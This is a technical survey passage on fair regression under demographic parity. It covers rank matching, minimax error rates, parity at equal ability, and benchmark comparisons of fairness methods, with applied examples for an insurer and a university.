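The most accurate blend removes the same fraction of the difference as bias created, so when bias accounts for half of the difference, the best blend removes half of it. α-relative improvement therefore has a use other than compromise. A designer who believed that biased records caused 30% of a pay gap would choose the α that removes 30% of it. Even when bias explains the whole difference, full parity leaves some error. The correct mean would be 50 for both groups, but the barycentre keeps the recorded average of 48, so every prediction is 2 too low.

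Nobody can estimate d from the biased records alone. A test set drawn from the same records will always favour f*, however biased those records are. The experiments on incomes, grades and crime rates therefore cannot settle the dispute, because scoring predictions against recorded outcomes amounts to assuming d is zero.

Whether a record is biased also depends on what it is used to predict. The DC insurance regulator's point about damage that wealthier drivers pay for themselves is a good objection if the aim is to predict how much damage drivers cause. It is weaker if the aim is to predict what the insurer will pay, because the insurer doesn't pay for damage that drivers don't claim.

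Defenders can also argue for parity without appealing to measurement error, as in the earlier case where the market pays members of B less for the same CV. In that case f* predicts market pay correctly and parity makes the prediction worse, but defenders argue that an employer should not reproduce market pay. The formula for the loss in accuracy does not distinguish this case from one where the groups differ in experience.

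### Parity among people of equal ability

One response to the critics is to compare only people who are alike in some relevant respect. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, May 2026) does this with a causal model of student grades. In the model, a student's underlying ability V and the sensitive attribute both influence coursework, which influences the later grade. A predictor is counterfactually fair if changing a student's group would leave the distribution of their prediction unchanged. To compute the change, the method estimates the student's ability from their features, then draws new features from students of the same ability in the other group.

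Generali Lince and colleagues proved that, in this model, counterfactual fairness, which applies to every causal route from the group to the prediction, is the same as demographic parity within each level of ability. This requirement is stricter than parity across the whole population. The model assumes that ability has the same distribution in every group, so predictions that have the same distribution across groups at each level of ability also have the same distribution overall.

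The best predictor again matches ranks, but it ranks students only against members of their own group with the same ability. In practice, the algorithm divides ability into intervals and matches ranks within each interval. Blending with f* works as before, with the same factor of (1 − √α)².

Their synthetic example shows how ordinary parity can go wrong. Ability is uniform between 0 and 1. It raises the outcome in one group and lowers it in the other, so matching ranks across whole groups pairs the most able members of one with the least able members of the other. The formula for the added error gives 1/4 for ordinary parity. If parity is required within each level of ability v, where the groups differ by 2v, the added error is v². This averages 1/3, a third more than under ordinary parity. A predictor that uses only ability and ignores the other features adds 5/12.

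These figures imply root-mean-square errors about 87, 100 and 112 times the base model's. The measured multiples were 85, 101 and 111. They are this large only because the outcome contained almost no noise.

Generali Lince and colleagues also predicted the first-year grades of Black and white law students, using data on more than 21,000 students. They estimated ability with a causal model and, separately, with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data into a few hidden variables. The table gives each result as a multiple of the uncorrected model's result.

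| Ability estimate | Method | Prediction error | Disparity at equal ability | Overall disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Ordinary parity | 1.052 | 0.088 | 0.005 |
| Causal model | Parity at equal ability | 1.054 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Autoencoder | Ordinary parity | 1.024 | 16.6 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder | Parity at equal ability | 1.002 | 0.2 | 0.769 |

The stricter requirement removed nearly all of both disparities with almost no extra error when the causal model estimated ability, but it left 77% of the overall disparity when the autoencoder did. That much disparity could not remain if the estimated ability had the same distribution in both groups, so the autoencoder's estimate probably differed by race. The correction would then have treated much of the racial difference in grades as a difference in ability. How much of the gap the method removed thus depended on the estimate,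 and the low error in the last row mostly reflects how little the method changed the predictions.

The method therefore does not settle the dispute between critics and defenders. Critics who believe that the groups differ in ability can reject its central assumption, while defenders can accept the assumption but object that the experiments measure accuracy against grades that Generali Lince and colleagues themselves describe as reflecting systemic bias. Because the 5% increase in error under the causal model is measured against those grades, it does not show whether the corrected predictions are worse estimates of what the students can do.

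## The best accuracy a fair estimator can guarantee from limited data

In the running example, parity adds 16 to the loss for a designer who knows f* and both groups' distributions exactly. In practice the designer has to learn them from n examples, and the resulting predictor will usually be less accurate than g*, the best fair predictor. The statistical minimax problem is to find how small this further loss can be.

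For any single population, some estimator does perfectly by luck. For example, an estimator that ignores its data and always uses the formula for g* from the running example has no further loss in that population but large errors in most others. Statisticians therefore judge an estimator by its worst-case error over a class of populations, such as all those where salary is a linear function of 20 features plus noise. The minimax rate is the lowest worst-case error that any fair estimator can achieve.

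The minimax rate measures error over the worst-case population, not the worst-case group, so an estimator can attain it and still predict badly for a small group.

### Distance from f* and distance from g*

Demographic parity adds error to a fair estimator's squared distance from f*, and this error remains even with unlimited data. The squared distance from g* excludes that error and can shrink to zero as the sample grows.

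In the running example, the root-mean-square distance between f* and g* is 4. Suppose a fair predictor learned from data is 1 away from g*. It is at least 4 away from f*, because g* is the closest fair predictor to f*, and at most 5 away by the triangle inequality. Its loss therefore exceeds that of f* by 16 to 25. A designer needs the distance from f* to decide whether to adopt parity, and the distance from g* to decide whether to collect more data after adopting it.

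Chzhen and Schreuder use the distance from f*. They consider estimators that, in every population of the class, very probably keep at most a fraction α of the unfairness of f*, where α = 0 means parity. For any such estimator, they proved that in the worst case, with at least some fixed probability,

squared distance from f* ≥ the larger of δ_n and (1 − √α)² U(f*)

Here δ_n is the minimax rate for the same class without any fairness requirement, and U(f*) is the unfairness of f*. The proof combines two facts. Ruling out unfair estimators cannot make the problem easier, so δ_n is still a lower bound, and any predictor that meets the fairness limit loses at least as much accuracy as partial parity requires.

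Unlike most minimax bounds, this one does not vanish as n grows. Chzhen and Schreuder compare it with results in robust statistics, where someone has corrupted a fixed share of the data and the error levels off at a value that depends on that share.

### Groups that differ by a fixed amount

To show that an estimator can reach this bound, up to a constant factor, Chzhen and Schreuder study a linear model with p features and K groups:

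Y = β·X + b_S + ξ

Everyone has the same slopes β, and each group has its own intercept b_s. The features are normal with the same distribution in every group, and the noise is normal with a known variance σ². The running example fits this model with intercepts of 50 and 40, except that its noise is unequal. Unfairness in this model is the weighted variance of the intercepts, which is again 16 in the example.

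The estimator fits the slopes and intercepts by least squares, then moves the intercepts towards their weighted average. For full parity, it gives every group that average as its intercept. Parity then holds exactly for any sample, because the slopes and the distribution of features are the same in all groups.

A partial target is harder, because the limit is a fraction of the true unfairness and the designer can only estimate that. Multiplying the differences between intercepts by √α would exceed the limit too often. Chzhen and Schreuder instead multiply them by

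√α × (1 − m/û)

where û is the square root of the estimated unfairness and m is a safety margin that shrinks as the sample grows. If m is larger than û, every group gets the same intercept.

Suppose α is 1/4, which allows a difference of 5 between the groups in the running example. With 20 features, a noise variance of 100 and 10,000 people, a 95% guarantee needs a margin of 2.7. Since û is about 4, the estimator cuts the difference to 1.6, far below the allowed 5. Chzhen and Schreuder found such margins too pessimistic in their simulations and used a smaller one, which would leave a difference of 4.4 here. The smaller margin reliably kept unfairness down but made predictions somewhat less accurate. Without a margin, almost half of the simulated predictors exceeded the limit.

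The estimation part of the error is of order

σ² (p + K) / n

This rate is the number of unknown slopes and intercepts divided by the number of examples, n, the same as for ordinary regression in this model. Requiring parity therefore adds error but doesn't make the model harder to learn. With 20 features, 2 groups and a noise variance of 100, the estimation error is 2,200/n, ignoring constants. It equals the error added by full parity at about 140 examples. At 10,000 examples it is 0.22, so nearly all of the distance from f* comes from requiring parity.

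The rate depends on the size of the total sample, not the size of the smallest group. In one simulation, Chzhen and Schreuder replaced five groups of 100 with groups of 5, 45, 100, 100 and 250, and the average error hardly changed. The estimated intercept of a group of 5 has a squared error of roughly σ²/5, fifty times that of a group of 250. But the group of 5 has a fiftieth of the weight, so the two groups contribute equally to the average.

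### Groups that differ in slopes and features

A shared slope is a strong assumption. If the feature is hours worked, the model above allows men and women to have different base salaries but not different hourly wages or different average hours. *Demographic Parity Constrained Minimax Optimal Regression under Linear Model*, by Fukuchi and Sakuma, allows both differences by giving each group its own slopes β_s and feature means. It assumes that the features are independent and that their variance is the same across features and groups.

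The best fair predictor measures how many standard deviations a person's f* lies above or below their group's mean, then converts that number to a prediction using the same mean and standard deviation for everyone. For normal distributions, this is the same as rank matching. The designer has to estimate every group's slopes and feature means, so the trained predictor will almost never satisfy parity exactly. Only a constant prediction is sure to satisfy it in every population.

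Fukuchi and Sakuma therefore require consistent fairness. Once the sample is large enough, the largest W2 distance between any two groups' predictions must be at most C/n^r with probability at least 1 − δ, where C does not depend on n. For d features, M groups and any r up to 1/2, they proved that the smallest worst-case squared distance from g* is of order

σ² B² dM / n

Demanding a faster approach to parity, up to r = 1/2, does not change this rate. They leave values of r above 1/2 open.

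The factor B has no counterpart in ordinary regression. It grows when the features predict outcomes much better in some groups than in others. Suppose two groups are equally large and f* has a standard deviation of 10 in one and 2 in the other. Parity gives both a standard deviation of 6. This triples both the spread of predictions in the second group and the errors the model makes in ordering that group's members, so the squared errors grow ninefold. In the first group they shrink to 0.36 of their original size. Averaged over the two groups, this part of the squared error is about 4.7 times as large as without parity.

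Differences in average outcomes do not raise the rate in this way. The theorem does not establish whether differences in feature means do, because only the upper bound has a term for them.

The table compares the two linear models for 20 features, 4 groups and 2,000 people, leaving out constants, noise and B.

| | Chzhen and Schreuder | Fukuchi and Sakuma |
|---|---|---|
| What differs between groups | Intercepts | Slopes and feature means |
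| Error is the distance from | f* | g* |
| Estimation rate | (p + K)/n | dM/n |
| Value in the example | 24/2,000 = 0.012 | 80/2,000 = 0.04 |

The rates differ because the models have different numbers of unknowns. When everyone shares the same slopes, all 2,000 people help to estimate them. But a group of 500 with its own slopes has only its own data for estimating all 20, and 20/500 is 0.04. An estimator that assumed shared slopes would fail in a population where the slopes differ, however much data it had, so the larger figure doesn't mean that the second estimator is worse.

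These figures show only how the errors scale. With four equal groups, Fukuchi and Sakuma's theorem requires at least 2,880 people, and Chzhen and Schreuder's requires about 4,200 for a 95% guarantee. For full parity, the estimation terms in Chzhen and Schreuder's upper and lower bounds differ by a constant factor of about 49,000, even without the terms for the confidence level.

### From ordinary regression to fair regression

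Both results depend on a particular linear model. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (Fukuchi, 2025) derives the fair minimax rate from the ordinary one, which statisticians already know for many kinds of regression, so a new model may not need a new proof. The theorem uses a looser version of consistent fairness, which requires only that, as every group's sample grows, the trained predictor converges in probability, at any speed, to one that satisfies parity.

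It makes these assumptions:

- The designer has no prior knowledge of how the groups differ or of how features relate to outcomes. Any group's distribution could have belonged to any other group.
- The average of two possible regression functions is also a possible regression function.
- Outcomes are bounded, and f* has a density in each group.
- The function that corrects a group's predictions has a slope between 1/L and L. In the running example the slope is 1, because the correction only shifts predictions. If the standard deviation of f* were 5 in group B, the correction would stretch B's predictions by a factor of 1.8.
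- The distribution of f* in each group satisfies a Poincaré-type inequality, which means that a function can vary across the group only if it has some slope where the group's members are. This excludes a group split into two separate salary bands, because a function could be flat within each band and jump in the gap between them.

Let E_n be the ordinary minimax error for one group from n examples, n_s the number of examples from group s, and w_s the group's weight. Fukuchi proved that

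E_n ≤ fair minimax error ≤ C [L² Σ_s w_s E_{n_s} + (ñ / ln ñ)^(−a/(a+b))]

where the error is the squared distance from g* and ñ is the smallest value of n_s/w_s, which is about n if the sample mirrors the population. The last term is the error from learning the corrections. The number a measures how fast simple approximations to them improve as they become more detailed, and b measures how fast the approximations grow in complexity.

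The lower bound comes from a population where all groups are identical. Parity does not reduce accuracy there, so g* is the same as f*. A fair algorithm produces one predictor per group, and the weighted average of these is an ordinary predictor trained on all n examples. Because squared loss is convex, the averaged predictor's error is at most the fair algorithm's average error. It also cannot be below the ordinary minimax error, so fair regression is at least as hard as ordinary regression.

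The upper bound comes from an explicit algorithm:

1. Fit a minimax-optimal ordinary regression to half of each group's data.
2. Use the model's predictions for the other half to estimate the correction for each group.
3. Apply the corrections to the model's predictions.

A correction with slope at most L multiplies the model's errors by at most L, and its squared errors by at most L². The correction also adds its own error. If ordinary regression is slower to learn than the correction, the fair rate is the same as the ordinary rate. In that case, no method that builds parity into training, whether with a constraint player or an adversary, can achieve a better worst-case rate.

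The error of ordinary regression usually shrinks more slowly than the error in the corrections, because regression takes many features as input and each correction takes a single number. Suppose the regression function is built from steps that each combine t variables, and all functions have two derivatives. Ignoring logarithms, the ordinary error then shrinks like n^(−4/(4+t)) and the error in the corrections like n^(−4/5). The exponent for the ordinary rate in Fukuchi's paper is half as large, probably by mistake. For t = 4 and n = 10,000 people, the two rates are about 0.01 and 0.0006.

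The theorem determines how the error falls with n but not how it depends on the number of groups. For a linear model with 20 features and four groups of 500, the ordinary error is of order 20/2,000 in the lower bound and 20/500 in the upper bound. The bounds differ by a factor of 4, the number of groups, which the theorem treats as a constant. Fukuchi and Sakuma proved that the larger figure is correct for their model.

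Fukuchi's conditions are milder than those in the earlier analysis of rank matching by Chzhen, Denis and colleagues. Fukuchi requires the base model to be good on average, not for almost every individual, and places no limits on how dense or sparse the predictions are. Fukuchi also argues that the new bound can shrink faster than 1/√n, while the earlier one cannot. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the earlier bound uses absolute distance and the new one uses squared distance. An absolute error of 1/√n corresponds to a squared error of about 1/n if errors are similar across people.

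The algorithm may also be hard to run because it searches for a set of corrections rather than simply matching ranks. The corrections must fit together so that each fair prediction equals the weighted average of the original predictions that lead to it, as in the rank-matching formula. Replacing this condition with a penalty makes the search easier, but Fukuchi gives no rate for that version.

Chzhen and Schreuder achieve exact parity from a finite sample by adding a little randomness to each rank in rank matching, which makes the ranks perfectly uniform in every group. Their guarantee holds for any base model and any population, but, like the smaller of the two bounds for ordinary rank matching, it averages over the samples the designer might have drawn. They left open whether the method is also as accurate as possible.

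### A stricter kind of parity is slower to learn

Requiring parity among people of equal ability makes learning harder. Generali Lince and colleagues proved that no estimator can guarantee that its squared distance from the best predictor satisfying this constraint shrinks faster than n^(−1/3), where n is the sample size. Their method matches this rate up to logarithmic factors. At this rate, reducing the squared distance tenfold takes 1,000 times as much data, compared with 10 times in the linear models.

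Ability is continuous, so almost no two people in the sample have exactly the same ability. The method therefore divides ability into intervals. Wide intervals group people of different abilities, while narrow ones contain too few people for reliable estimates. The best compromise uses about n^(1/3) intervals.

The lower bound shows that no method avoids the problem in the worst case. In the hardest populations, predictions fall into two bands with a gap between them. One group always has half its members in each band. In the other group, the share varies slightly with ability. This variation is too small to detect from n people, but it determines who has to move across the gap. Allowing a small amount of unfairness that shrinks at about the same rate does not help. The theorem doesn't rule out that populations without such a gap are easier to learn.

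### Wrong models, hidden groups and small groups

All these rates are guaranteed only if the true population belongs to the chosen class. When Chzhen and Schreuder applied their linear estimator to data on crime in American communities, they first had to subtract each group's average features, and the estimator still could not reach very low levels of unfairness. The features were probably not normally distributed, in which case moving the intercepts equalises only the groups' mean predictions, however much data is available.

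The theorems also assume that the predictor may use group membership. Chzhen and Schreuder's lower bound still applies to attribute-unaware predictors, because predictors that ignore the group are among those it covers. But it may be far too low for them, since parity can reduce accuracy more when the predictor can't use the group. Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan proved upper bounds for their unaware method but no matching lower bound, so their results don't show whether another method could do better.

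Small groups remain the largest practical gap, because an average over the population can hide them. Fukuchi and Sakuma's bound on the remaining unfairness is proportional to 1/√(n p), where n is the sample size and p is the smallest group's share, so it is five times as large for a share of 1% as for one of 25%. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) gives a sample size sufficient for near-parity in the data to carry over to the population. For two groups, this size is proportional to (1/p_A + 1/p_B)², which is about 640 times as large when one group has a share of 1% as when both have half. This is probably pessimistic, because estimating a small group's average to a given precision takes a fixed number of its members, so the total sample should need to grow only in proportion to 1/p.

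*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that, without assumptions about the population, no procedure that learns from finite data can guarantee equal performance across groups, even if a perfectly accurate and fair rule exists. This is because the sample contains too few members of rare groups to learn how they behave.

In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, a single linear model serves two groups, and fairness means equal losses instead of demographic parity. The paper shows that even with a minimax-optimal estimator, estimation error can raise one group's loss while lowering the other's, so the designer may favour a group without intending to. If the groups' slopes are similar, the best remedy is to collect more data on the group that has higher priority or more variable features. If the slopes are very different and the feature distributions are unknown, the best remedy is to sample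 the groups more evenly.

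## How the methods compare on the same data

In 2020, Chzhen and colleagues compared rank matching with five other methods on five datasets. They predicted crime rates in American communities from one dataset and grades from the other four, which covered law students, young people in a national survey, Portuguese secondary-school pupils, and 5,000 students at an unnamed university (first-semester averages). The sensitive attribute was gender for the Portuguese pupils and the university students, and race in the other three datasets. They split each dataset at random 30 times, each time training on 70% of the data and testing on the rest.

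The table shows results for random forests, with the mean squared error first and the KS gap second. The last column estimates the average KS gap that a predictor with exact parity would have on the same test set. This gap is above zero because two finite samples from the same distribution never match perfectly.

| Data | Plain forest | Agarwal and colleagues | Rank matching | Gap expected by chance |
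|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.020 / 0.45 | 0.029 / 0.13 | 0.033 / 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Law students | 0.046 / 0.11 | 0.050 / 0.04 | 0.064 / 0.02 | 0.03 |
| National survey | 0.055 / 0.55 | 0.065 / 0.07 | 0.070 / 0.03 | unknown |
| Portuguese pupils | 3.59 / 0.45 | 3.87 / 0.07 | 4.18 / 0.02 | 0.12 |
| University | 1.31 / 0.10 | 1.40 / 0.02 | 1.49 / 0.01 | 0.04 |

Rank matching had the smallest gap and the largest error on every dataset. Compared with the method of Agarwal and colleagues, its error was about 12% higher on average and its gap about 53% smaller.

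The crime results agree well with the theory. The average crime rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.35 in one group of communities and 0.13 in the other, and the groups were almost equal in size. Parity must therefore add at least 0.25 × 0.22², or 0.012, to the lowest achievable error. Rank matching added 0.013 to the forest's error and left a gap of 0.08 between the groups, which is close to what chance alone would produce.

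Some of the other gaps are too small to be credible. Each test set of Portuguese pupils has only about 195 people, so even under exact parity the measured gap would average about 0.12 by chance if the predictions had no ties, yet the reported gap for rank matching is 0.02. Perhaps the test pupils were also used as the unlabelled data for computing the ranks, which would make the gap artificially small. The university and law-school gaps are also below the level expected by chance, so small differences between methods in those rows mean little.

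Rank matching sometimes lost a lot of accuracy. With linear regression on the survey data, it raised the error by a third, from 0.153 to 0.203, while reducing the gap from 0.73 to 0.09. With forests on the law data, the error rose by 39% although the original gap was only 0.11. Parity cannot explain all of that rise. When predictions lie between 0 and 1, W2² is never larger than the KS gap, and about 85% of the students are white, so the price formula allows an increase of at most 0.014, but the actual increase was 0.018. An imperfect base model or a change in its settings could account for the rest.

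### Comparing methods at the same level of fairness

The way Chzhen and colleagues chose each model's settings also affected their results. Using cross-validation on the training data, they shortlisted the settings whose error was within 10% of the lowest, then picked the one with the smallest KS gap. A setting with 11% more error than the lowest was therefore excluded even if it removed the gap entirely. If the strength of a fairness penalty is among the settings, this rule limits how far a method can move towards parity. Rank matching has no such setting and is designed to achieve full parity.

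As a result, the methods end up at different levels of fairness, and a lower error with a larger gap is neither better nor worse than the reverse. Partial corrections allow a rough comparison. Applying 86% of the rank-matching correction to the crime forest would leave a gap of about 0.13, if the gap shrinks in proportion. The added error grows with the square of the fraction applied, so the total would be about

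0.020 + 0.86² × 0.013 = 0.030

The method of Agarwal and colleagues had an error of 0.029 at that gap, so the two offer nearly the same trade-off on these data. Similarly, for linear regression on the survey data, the most accurate competing method had an error of 0.156 and a gap of 0.50, and a partial correction with that gap would have an error of about 0.16. Rank matching looks worse there mostly because it goes much further towards parity.

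A better design fixes the level of fairness before comparing errors. Petrulionyte and colleagues did this in July 2026 for their 21 partly synthetic tasks. They measured disparity as the variance of the average prediction across values of the sensitive attribute, and set a tight, a medium and a loose limit on it for each task. For each method, they selected the model with the lowest validation error among those within the limit. The method whose selected model had the lowest test error won. They repeated this with 11 random seeds, for 231 runs.

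One of their own two algorithms won most often at every limit. It differentiates through several training steps of the network that estimates the averages, to account for how that network would respond to a change in the predictor. An adversary of the type that Zhang and colleagues introduced never came first or second. But this is a poor test of adversaries as a way to reach full parity, because the adversary also removes differences in spread, which reduces accuracy without improving the fairness score. Counting wins also ignores their size, so a win by 0.1% counts as much as a win by 20%.

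Petrulionyte and colleagues left out rank matching because their sensitive attributes are continuous and have several dimensions. Almost every person then has a unique combination of values, so there are no groups within which to compute ranks.

### Editing the weights of a neural network

In *Post-processing for Fair Regression via Explainable SVD*, Zuo, Zhu and Khalili (2025) correct a trained neural network by changing its weights. They multiply a layer's weight matrix by a second matrix, built from the difference between the groups' average inputs to that layer. They then apply singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits the product into separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value. The squares of the singular values add up to almost exactly the squared difference between the groups' average outputs, so shrinking these values brings the averages closer together.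 A similar step reduces the difference between the groups' covariances. They then refit the network's last layer to recover some accuracy.

The corrected network makes predictions without using anyone's group. Equal means and covariances at the layer's output guarantee parity if the layer's inputs are normally distributed within each group, but not otherwise, as the example with two occupations showed.

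Zuo and colleagues compared their method with rank matching and with the private method of Xian and colleagues on two datasets, using 50 random splits. The other two methods need each person's group, but Zuo and colleagues assumed that the true group is unavailable at prediction time, so they used groups predicted by another model. The table again gives the error first and the KS gap second.

| Method | Law school | COMPAS |
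|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.055 / 0.376 | 0.185 / 0.256 |
| Rank matching, guessed groups | 0.061 / 0.267 | 0.403 / 0.271 |
| Xian and colleagues, guessed groups | 0.062 / 0.258 | 0.227 / 0.156 |
| SVD | 0.088 / 0.235 | 0.214 / 0.130 |

At a milder setting on the law data, Zuo and colleagues report that rank matching and the SVD method have the same gap, 0.267, but rank matching has a lower error, 0.061 compared with 0.070. They nevertheless describe the trade-offs on this data as similar.

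On COMPAS, the SVD method did best of the three corrections on both measures, but the rank-matching result looks like a technical failure. The outcome is whether someone reoffends, recorded as 0 or 1, so predicting 0.5 for everyone gives an error of 0.25 and a gap of zero. Rank matching had a larger error and a larger gap than this constant prediction, and its error varied widely between splits, with a standard deviation of 0.147. Zuo and colleagues' printed formula for rank matching omits the person's own group from the weighted average. The code probably includes it, since omitting it would have given white law students predictions near zero and an error far larger than the reported 0.061.

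### Methods that never see the group

A comparison from May 2026 concentrates on predictors that cannot use the group. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, introduce FAUST, which corrects a trained model in four steps:

1. Estimate each person's expected outcome and how strongly their features point to one group or the other.
2. Pair people whose features are more common in one group with people whose features are more common in the other, at the lowest total cost.
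3. Move the predictions within each pair towards each other, partly or all the way.
4. Train a random forest to reproduce the corrected predictions from the two estimates in the first step, so that it can make predictions for new people.

FAUST was tested on the law and crime data with 10 random splits and linear regression as the base model. It was compared with the algorithm of Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, with FRAPPÉ, which trains a small neural network to add a correction to each prediction, and with a method that predicts each person's group and then matches ranks.

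FAUST matched or beat all three other methods in the trade-off between error and disparity, and it ran up to 28 times faster than the algorithm of Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan. On the crime data, rank matching with guessed groups had a worse trade-off than that algorithm. FRAPPÉ became unstable as its fairness penalty increased, so its error rose without the predictions reaching parity.

FAUST can lose accuracy for no benefit when there is little disparity to correct. In a simulation where the features carried almost no information about the group, it pulled predictions towards the overall mean and made them less accurate. Measuring the original gap between groups before applying FAUST would help a designer avoid this.

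### Why nobody can merge the published tables

A designer choosing between minimax group fairness and parity would want the worst-group loss and the KS gap for both methods on the same data. None of these comparisons reports both measures. For minimax methods, *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021), the revised version of the paper that introduced MinimaxFair, provides the closest evidence. It reports group losses for the crime data but no KS gaps.

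Combining its results with those of the parity studies might seem possible, because so many of them use the same crime dataset. But they use it in different ways:

| Study | Communities | Groups | Error measure | Disparity measure | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diana and colleagues | 1,594 | Most common race | Squared error in each group | None | Training data |
| Chzhen and colleagues | 1,994 | Two, by share of Black residents | Squared error | KS gap | New data |
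| *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* | 1,994 | Four, by most common race | Quantile loss | KS gap | New data |
| Generali Lince and colleagues | 1,994 | Majority white or not | Squared error | KS gap, W2 and total variation | New data |
| Petrulionyte and colleagues | 1,994 | None, ten continuous variables | Squared error | Variance of average predictions | New data |

The MinimaxFair result comes from the training data and the rank-matching result from new communities, so comparing them directly would lead to false conclusions. MinimaxFair ended with a worst-group error slightly below 0.02, lower than the overall error of 0.033 after rank matching.

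The law data are just as hard to combine. Generali Lince and colleagues report an error of 0.0101 for predicting the same grade for everyone. That is about a tenth of the 0.107 that Chzhen and colleagues report for their unconstrained linear model on a dataset with the same name and the same 20,649 students, so the two teams must have defined or scaled the grades differently.

In the running example, rank matching closes the KS gap but raises the worst-group loss from 140 to 204. Reporting both measures for every method on the same test data would show how often the conflict between them is this sharp in real populations.

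### What each method requires

Accuracy is only one reason to choose a method. The next table compares the practical requirements.

| Method | Guarantee | Group needed to predict? | Overlapping groups? | Retraining? | Random predictions? | Main computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinimaxFair | Nearly the smallest worst-group loss on the training data, but not parity | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but averaging is safe for squared loss | One weighted regression per round |
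| Constraint player (Agarwal and colleagues) | Gap near the chosen tolerance at every cutoff | No | Possible with extra constraints | Yes | Yes | One fit per round, on a much larger dataset or with a shortcut |
| Adversary | None for typical neural networks | No | Yes, by predicting several attributes | Yes | No | Training at least two networks and tuning the penalty |
| Rank matching | Small expected KS gap for any model if every group is large | Yes | No | No | Only a tiny jitter | Sorting each group's predictions once |
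| Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan | Small violation if the group model is accurate | No | No | No, but needs a group model | Yes | Many passes through unlabelled data |
| FAUST | None yet for finite samples | No | No, two groups only | No, but needs a group model | No | Seconds for about 10,000 people |
| SVD | Parity if a layer's inputs are normal and the groups' means and covariances match | No | No, two groups only | Two layers | No | Decomposing one layer's weights and refitting the last |

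When a designer wants to protect people by both race and sex, the groups overlap, so a Black woman belongs to two of them. MinimaxFair can weight each group separately. Rank matching requires each person to have exactly one rank, so the designer must divide the population into separate combinations of race and sex. Parity across these combinations also ensures parity by race and by sex, but each combination has fewer people from whom to estimate ranks.

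### An insurer that may not use the attribute

Suppose a car insurer wants its premiums to have the same distribution for Black and white drivers but may not use race to set a price. Diana and colleagues name credit and insurance as fields where using protected attributes as inputs is illegal. The insurer therefore can't use ordinary rank matching, which requires each driver's race as an input.

Guessing each driver's race and then matching ranks is not a reliable substitute. Generali Lince and colleagues prove this with a counterexample, restated here in dollars. Suppose two groups are the same size, and the insurer knows only each driver's expected claims, which are spread evenly from $0 to $1,000 in the first group and from $500 to $1,000 in the second. The insurer's best guess is that everyone above $500 belongs to the second group. Half of the first group then receives the wrong correction,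 and the KS gap falls only from 0.5 to 0.25.

The insurer would probably also reject random premiums. This makes the constraint player and the algorithm of Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan less suitable, because both make random predictions, and averaging them to remove the randomness could break parity.

With two groups, FAUST is the best method to try first, since it needs no retraining and did well against the other attribute-unaware corrections. For a continuous attribute such as age, or for several attributes at once, adversarial debiasing is more suitable. *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026) uses it as the main example of building fairness into training. The paper also describes transforming the features before training so that they are independent of the group. Any model that uses only the transformed features then satisfies parity, but if the transformation differs by group, the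 insurer needs to know the customer's group when it quotes a price.

With any of these methods, the insurer needs data on race to train the correction and to check the KS gap on drivers not used in training. Insurers in Washington, DC, do not record race, so an insurer there would have to infer it, and errors in the inferred labels could leave a disparity that its tests would not detect. The insurer should also ask a lawyer whether FAUST itself counts as using race, since its corrections depend on how strongly a driver's features indicate one group.

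If the insurer instead wants accurate premiums for every group, MinimaxFair is a better fit. It uses race to weight the training data, but the insurer does not need a customer's race to quote a price.

### A university that may use the attribute

Suppose a university predicts first-semester grades to place students in courses, and is allowed to use their gender. Rank matching is a good first choice because it works with the university's existing model, and the records of earlier students can supply the unlabelled data.

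The choice of regression model may matter more than the choice of fairness method. On the university data in the 2020 comparison, the forest had an error of 1.49 after rank matching, while linear regression had an error of 2.24 without any fairness correction. On all five datasets, the rank-matched forest was at least as accurate as the uncorrected linear model. This supports Fukuchi's advice that practitioners can focus on improving ordinary regression and then correct the result.

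The method of Agarwal and colleagues had a lower error than rank matching on the university data (1.40 versus 1.49), and its gap was also below the level expected by chance. A university that can retrain its model and accept randomized predictions should test both methods on its own students. If it prefers rank matching but finds the increase in error from 1.31 too large, it can apply half of the correction. That would halve the differences between the groups' predictions at every rank and raise the error only to about 1.36.

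The guarantee is weaker for small groups. With 2,500 men and 2,500 women in the unlabelled data, it limits the expected KS gap to 0.12. If the university also wants parity by race, it has to match ranks within each combination of race and gender. For a combination with 40 students, the limit is 0.94, which guarantees almost nothing. The university could pool several years of records, or merge some groups and accept that disparities within the merged groups may remain.
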